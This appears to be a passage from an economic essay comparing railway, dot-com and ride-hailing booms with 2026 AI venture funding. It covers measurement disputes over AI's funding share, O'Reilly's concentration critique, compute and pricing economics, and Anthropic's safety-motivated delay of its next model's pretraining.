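| **US ride-hailing, 2010–18** | Venture funds and other large institutions | Policy rate of 0–2.5% | 36% of adults had used it by 2018 | Two companies and their apps |

The belief that whoever claims a market first will keep it is at least as old as the railways, and so is investing heavily before anyone can know the profits. In three of the four cases, investors seem to have paid for capacity or customers earlier than a cautious business would have. None of this required very low interest rates. Falling yields may have helped in the 1840s, but the dot-com boom grew while safe investments paid well.

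The main change after 2008 was that companies could lose money for longer before the public saw their accounts. Webvan went public five months after its first deliveries and Amazon three years after its founding, so when stock market investors lost confidence, the weaker dot-coms were gone within about two years. Uber, by contrast, stayed private for a decade. Low interest rates and changes in securities law that began in 1996 helped to fill the funds that made this possible.

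The other change was that after 2008 a company could spend the money on subsidising its customers for years across hundreds of cities. Dot-coms had also sold goods below cost, but few could afford to do it for long. Such spending may win users quickly, but it leaves no track or cable for someone else to use if the company fails.

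## AI companies after interest rates rose

Startups worldwide raised a record $698.3 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, although the Federal Reserve had raised rates and its policy rate never fell below 3.5 percent in that period. This suggests that startups can grow at a loss even when money is not nearly free. Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) takes these funding figures from the research company CB Insights. AI companies received $495.5 billion, or 71 percent of the total. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, raised $132 billion, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $95 billion. The number of deals fell by 18 percent, so the extra money went to fewer companies.

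The table splits US venture investment into AI and everything else, using figures from PitchBook-NVCA.

| Year | AI ($ billion) | Everything else ($ billion) | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38.3 | 118.0 | 25% |
| 2021 | 121.2 | 237.4 | 34% |
| 2022 | 84.1 | 152.5 | 36% |
| 2023 | 70.6 | 95.6 | 42% |
| 2024 | 115.8 | 99.4 | 54% |
| 2025 | 209.0 | 110.2 | 65% |
| First half of 2026 | 355.9 | 56.8 | 86% |

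Megadeals made up 87.5 percent of US venture dollars in the first half of 2026. An earlier PitchBook-NVCA report found that five companies had taken $195.6 billion in the first quarter. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that AI's share for the year had slipped to 82.7 percent of $515.8 billion by the end of September. That implies a share of roughly 69 percent in the third quarter.

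The announced size of the largest rounds can overstate how much new money they raised. The $65 billion round Anthropic announced in the second quarter, for example, included $15 billion that investors had already committed.

### Why counts of AI's share differ

Estimates of AI's share of worldwide venture funding differ by source. For the third quarter of 2025, Crunchbase data put it at 46 percent, according to Reuters' *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows* (2025), while PitchBook put it at 64 percent, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI delivers record share of venture deal value in third quarter* (2025). The gap is wider for 2025 as a whole. Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) put the share at just over a quarter, while PitchBook put it at more than half, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026).

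The main difficulty in measuring AI investment is deciding what an AI company is. Kyle Stanford, PitchBook's director of venture research, told Fortune (2025) that AI is not a single technology or a subset of companies but "is becoming part of everything". If a company that has sold accounting software since 2018 adds an AI assistant in 2025, a broad count may treat its next funding round as AI investment, while a narrow one will leave it out. Under the broad count, AI's share of investment can rise even if investors keep backing the same companies.

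Data firms also revise their figures as they learn of more deals and relabel companies. Crunchbase put AI's share of venture funding in the third quarter of 2026 at 64 percent. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) describes this as 14 points higher than a year before, which implies an earlier share of 50 percent. Crunchbase's figure at the time was 46 percent. Similarly, NVCA put AI's share of US investment in 2024 at 50.9 percent, but the later figures in the table give 54 percent.

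Crunchbase and CB Insights reported similar figures for worldwide AI investment in the third quarter of 2026, $102 billion and $103.3 billion. Their totals for all startups differed more, at $159 billion and $187.2 billion, so AI's share was 64 percent by Crunchbase's count and 55 percent by CB Insights'. The accounting firm KPMG put the total for all startups at $170.9 billion, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026).

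All the counts show AI's share of venture money growing quickly. Even by Bain's narrow count, it rose from 7 percent in 2023 to 15 percent in 2024 and over 25 percent in 2025. It is safe to say that most venture money in the United States in 2026 goes to AI companies, but small changes in the share from one report to the next may mean very little.

### Two markets at one interest rate

Like the dot-com boom, the AI boom shows that investors don't need near-zero interest rates to put large sums into fast-growing, unprofitable companies. The AI boom is much larger than the dot-com boom, and it came after venture funds and founders had supposedly grown used to raising money at near-zero rates.

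US investment outside AI fell by 60 percent between 2021 and 2023 and has barely recovered. In 2025 it was still below its 2019 level, even before adjusting for inflation. One would expect this if low interest rates had been supporting ordinary startups. But some of the weakness comes from reclassification, because software companies that would once have been counted outside AI now count as AI.

Funding can also be compared by round size, which doesn't depend on how companies are labeled. Calculated from PitchBook-NVCA's percentages, US rounds below $100 million totaled about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. Investment in these rounds was therefore roughly flat, while the annualized total for all rounds almost quadrupled. PitchBook-NVCA attributes the valuations of 2021 to low rates and abundant money, which raised prices broadly, and those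 of 2026 mainly to expectations about AI.

Higher profit expectations can easily outweigh higher interest rates. If the return investors want rises from 11 to 15 percent a year, a profit ten years away loses 30 percent of its present value. Anthropic's valuation, excluding newly raised money, rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in the three months before its $65 billion round. If expected profits rose by the same proportion, they would more than offset two such increases in the required return.

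Much of the money for AI also comes from outside the venture funds that pension funds invest in. In 2025 SoftBank led a $40 billion round for OpenAI, and Meta led a $14.3 billion investment in the data company Scale AI, according to a Crunchbase News article posted on CryptoRank. Large technology companies build their own data centres with profits and borrowed money. A company that spends its own profits doesn't have to persuade pension funds to move money out of bonds. Higher rates give it a better return on idle cash, but managers who think they may otherwise miss the most important product in decades have little reason to hold cash for a 4 percent return.

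Companies that rely on debt are more exposed to rising rates. CoreWeave rents out computing power for AI, and Dominguez reports that its bonds yield 15 percent, although the venture newsletter Newcomer calculates that CoreWeave's business needs rates closer to 6 percent. On $10 billion of new borrowing, interest would be $1.5 billion a year at 15 percent and $600 million at 6 percent. The policy rate was about 4 percent, so most of CoreWeave's 15 percent must reflect lenders' doubts about being repaid. Still, a further rise in rates would hurt such borrowers well before it hurt a company that had just raised $65 billion by selling shares. Another data centre company, Firmus, withdrew its planned listing.

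### O'Reilly's comparison with ride-hailing

In March 2024 O'Reilly predicted that AI would repeat the history of ride-hailing. He compared Silicon Valley to a centrally planned economy in which entrepreneurs compete for the approval of a few rich investors before customers have had much chance to choose. Training a large model costs so much that only a handful of companies can do it. Their investors expect enormous returns, perhaps a hundredfold, which a company can deliver only by dominating its market.

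O'Reilly thought this would cut experiment short in several ways:

- OpenAI was quickly taking over profitable uses of AI, such as making images and writing software, which dozens or hundreds of companies might otherwise have explored.
- Startups that built products on OpenAI's models had to pay fees to a company that could later compete with them.
- If OpenAI paid to settle copyright claims over its training data, smaller companies and open-source projects might be unable to afford the same terms.
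- Microsoft, Amazon and Google were investing in model makers through partnerships, partly by providing computing power, and these could serve the same purpose as buying up future rivals.

The prediction about money has held up well. OpenAI and Anthropic together received about a third of all venture investment in the first three quarters of 2026. Fewer people also decided where money went, since five venture firms raised 73.1 percent of the new money that US funds collected in the first quarter. CB Insights' *State of AI Q2’26* (2026) reported that the number of deals worldwide in the second quarter was the lowest in a decade.

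OpenAI, investors' early favourite, has not kept a safe lead. By mid-2026 it had raised $181.9 billion of venture money and Anthropic $124.3 billion, yet Anthropic's last valuation was higher, at $965 billion against $852 billion. Dominguez cites figures from Ramp, which sells expense software, showing that 43.8 percent of businesses were paying Anthropic in September and 40.6 percent were paying OpenAI. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than most businesses. Still, Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI despite raising less money, which Sidecar never managed against Uber.

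The same figures suggest that customers are not locked in. Ramp found that 55.9 percent of businesses were paying for AI of any kind. Given the other two percentages, at least 28.5 percent of businesses must have been paying both companies, or about half of all those that paid for AI. Like drivers with two ride-hailing apps, these customers can shift their work to whichever product is better that month.

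New companies also kept appearing. According to International Business Times, half of the venture money invested in the third quarter of 2026 went to companies founded since 2022. PitchBook-NVCA estimates that 5,674 US startups raised their first venture round in the first half of the year, a pace that would set a record if it continued. It says AI has made software cheaper to build, because coding tools speed up the work and founders can use existing models instead of training their own. Rented servers similarly lowered costs for internet startups after 2006.

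O'Reilly expected OpenAI to dominate programming, among other fields. Two years later, Anthropic had a popular coding tool, Claude Code, and investors valued the coding startup Cognition at $26 billion. SpaceX, which had merged with the model maker xAI earlier in the year, agreed to buy another coding startup, the four-year-old Cursor, for $60 billion. The price shows that a newcomer could succeed in a field where the giants also competed, but the sale would end Cursor's independence.

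O'Reilly's argument therefore fits the makers of the largest models better than the companies that build products with them. A few founders can test a new use of AI cheaply, but a new rival to OpenAI needs billions of dollars before it has anything to sell. We also can't observe the market O'Reilly would have preferred, in which more companies might have tried cheaper or more specialised models. So far, several rich companies have competed at great expense, and customers seem to have had real choices.

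### Money as computing power

Uber's investors paid for discounts and driver bonuses, and the benefit to riders faded when the payments stopped. David George of a16z said, in a podcast that Dong reported on, that money spent on computing power directly improves an AI company's product. If he is right, AI companies can make better use of large sums than Uber did.

An AI company can improve its product by using more computing power to train a more capable model, or to run an existing model for longer on each question and for more customers at once. Better results then bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power. If each step works, a company that starts with more money builds a better product, and its lead grows.

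This is a more persuasive reason for very large funding rounds than ride-hailing companies had. It also fits the exception that O'Reilly makes for SpaceX. But several things could stop the lead from growing:

- Rivals can buy computing power too. If OpenAI and Anthropic both double their spending, each may end up where it started relative to the other.
- Supply may not keep up. Aram Verdiyan, who spoke in the same podcast, thinks the shortage is in power connections and data centres, not in demand. While supply is limited, extra money partly just raises prices.
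- A trained model loses its value quickly when a better or cheaper one appears.

Data centres may outlast the companies that ordered them, as the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s did. The buildings and power connections should stay useful for years, though the chips will go out of date much sooner. In this respect the AI boom is closer to the railways than to ride-hailing. If investors lose their money, somebody else will probably take over the data centres and run them.

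### Whether AI companies sell below cost

An extra user costs a social network almost nothing, but every answer from an AI model requires inference, the industry's term for running a trained model, which uses computing power. On a June 2026 podcast, Ev Randle, a partner at Benchmark, said that inference has overturned the usual ways of judging a software company. The interview appears in Dong's Wallstreetcn article, *颠覆VC常识！Benchmark合伙人：AI时代的投资估值新模式*.

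Investors used to like software companies that kept at least 70 to 80 percent of revenue after direct costs. Randle says such a high margin is now a bad sign in an AI product, because it suggests customers aren't using the AI features. In Randle's account, a software company also used to become a safer investment as it grew. It first showed that people wanted the product, then that it could sell it profitably, then that the market was large. Now a company can have well over $1 billion in revenue without having proved its unit economics or that its product will stay different from others. Randle suspects the risk may even increase with size.

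A company with low margins can still be a good business if its customers spend enough. Randle says a customer who once spent $200,000 a year on a software product might now spend $20 million on an AI one. With a 75 percent margin, the software company would have $150,000 left to cover research and other fixed costs, while the AI company would have $8 million even with a 40 percent margin.

Even a margin of 40 percent means that the price more than covers the cost of running the product. Selling below cost in the sense of the predatory pricing cases would require a negative margin. Three different things could make an AI company lose money:

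| | Invented example | Like |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat fees** | A $20 monthly plan costs $5 to serve for a light user and $60 for a heavy one | MoviePass |
| **Prices below running costs** | Every $1 of use costs $1.20 of computing power | Uber's cheapest fares |
| **Training costs** | A model earns $4 billion more than it costs to run, but cost $5 billion to train | A drug company's research |

Only the first two are subsidies to current users. In the third case, each sale reduces the loss. Whether the company should have trained the model depends on how long the company can sell it before a better one appears, and on whether the next model will cost even more.

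Public evidence does not show which of these best describes the leading AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed for stock market listings by mid-2026, but the filings were confidential, so outsiders couldn't examine the companies' costs. In 2024, O'Reilly suspected from press reports about Anthropic's margins that the leaders could satisfy investors only by crushing their competitors. The leaders have gained many more paying customers since then.

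The amount customers pay for AI tools is some evidence that AI companies aren't simply repeating what happened in ride-hailing. Randle says developers at Benchmark's portfolio companies each spend $3,000 a month on Claude Code, or $36,000 a year. People tried UberX partly because it cost half as much as a taxi, but a low price doesn't explain spending $36,000 a year on a tool. The price may still be less than the computing power costs, but when a company charges by use, its heaviest users at least pay more as they use more.

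Subsidies could also reach a model maker indirectly, through its customers. Suppose a startup sells a $20 subscription and pays a model maker $30 for the computing its customer uses. The model maker earns a profit on the sale, but $10 of the $30 comes from the startup's investors. If investors stopped funding the startup, the model maker would lose some of those sales, even though its prices had always covered its costs.

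Customers are free to switch, so AI companies would find it hard to recover their losses later by raising prices. Randle points out that open models, which anyone can download and run, can already meet all of an ordinary user's everyday needs at much lower cost. If open models reached 95 percent of the ability of the best closed ones and progress then stopped, the leading companies would find it difficult to charge extra. If the leaders instead built systems that could improve themselves, they might be able to charge almost whatever they liked. Randle calls which of these will happen a question worth trillions of dollars. The companies' value seems to depend mostly on the answer, and much less on the policy rate.

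### Other reasons to release quickly

Rivalry between laboratories is one reason AI companies would hurry even without investors urging them on. Hoffman expects the first company to reach large scale to keep its customers, but many AI customers already pay two suppliers. A company that falls behind can lose work to a rival within weeks and win it back by catching up. Companies release new models often because a lead doesn't last, which is nearly the opposite of Hoffman's reason for speed.

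Governments add to the pressure. According to NVCA's summary of US policy in the mid-2026 PitchBook-NVCA report, competition with China was shaping rules on technology, investment and exports, and the Trump administration preferred voluntary coordination with AI companies to licensing them. A government that fears falling behind another country is less likely to delay its own companies' releases, although this doesn't show that any particular release came sooner.

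Investors and founders also believe the gains could be extraordinary. Verdiyan argues that AI competes with human labour as well as with other software. American healthcare spends perhaps $60 billion to $100 billion a year on information technology, but Verdiyan puts the administrative work that AI could take over at about $1 trillion. George says the US economy spends about 40 times as much on labour as on software. Both have money in AI companies, so their estimates are not neutral. But someone who believes them would accept years of losses whether interest rates were zero or 6 percent.

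Finally, many people want the products. Verdiyan says that AI companies reached $100 billion in revenue in four years, while online business software took 15 years to do so. George gives the example of Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Large law firms signed up early but didn't use it much. Use rose sharply once newer models could reason through a problem in steps, and some of the firms' clients began asking their lawyers to use it. A better product, rather than a lower price, seems to have created the demand in that case.

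Some reported revenue is less reliable. Verdiyan describes startups leaving an accelerator, a training programme for new companies, claiming that their annual revenue has gone from nothing to $5 million in a month. They have often multiplied one month's sales by 12, and some of their customers are startups in the same programme. Verdiyan guesses that perhaps one in nine such companies has real recurring revenue in the millions. Demand may also be growing more slowly. Ramp's figures show that more businesses are paying for AI, but spending per company is levelling off.

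These causes are hard to separate from the supply of capital. Investors who expect large gains fund better models, which create demand and strengthen those expectations. Companies could hardly have trained the largest models without enormous outside investment, so the present pace probably required plentiful capital, though that capital did not have to be cheap.

### Anthropic's delay

Large investments do not seem to force a company to move as fast as possible. Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in the spring of 2026, but on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it had put off training its next major model. ABC News reported the announcement the same day in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

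Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Amodei wanted time to protect the company's models better against theft and to improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they do what their developers intend. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to working on alignment.

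Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Amodei said that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until it had better filters against misuse.

These decisions are good evidence that a heavily funded company can choose to slow down. The paused releases are stronger evidence than the training delay, because holding back a finished product means giving up sales. During a training delay, customers can keep using the current models and smaller-scale research continues. Plentiful money may even have made the decision to slow down easier, since a company with tens of billions of dollars can afford to wait six weeks more easily than a startup with six months of cash left.

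The training delay seems to have little effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. Pretraining is only one step among many, and other companies keep working while Anthropic waits. Amodei wants them to slow down as well, but each faces the same choice as the firms in the two-firm race, where holding back alone mostly helps the rival.
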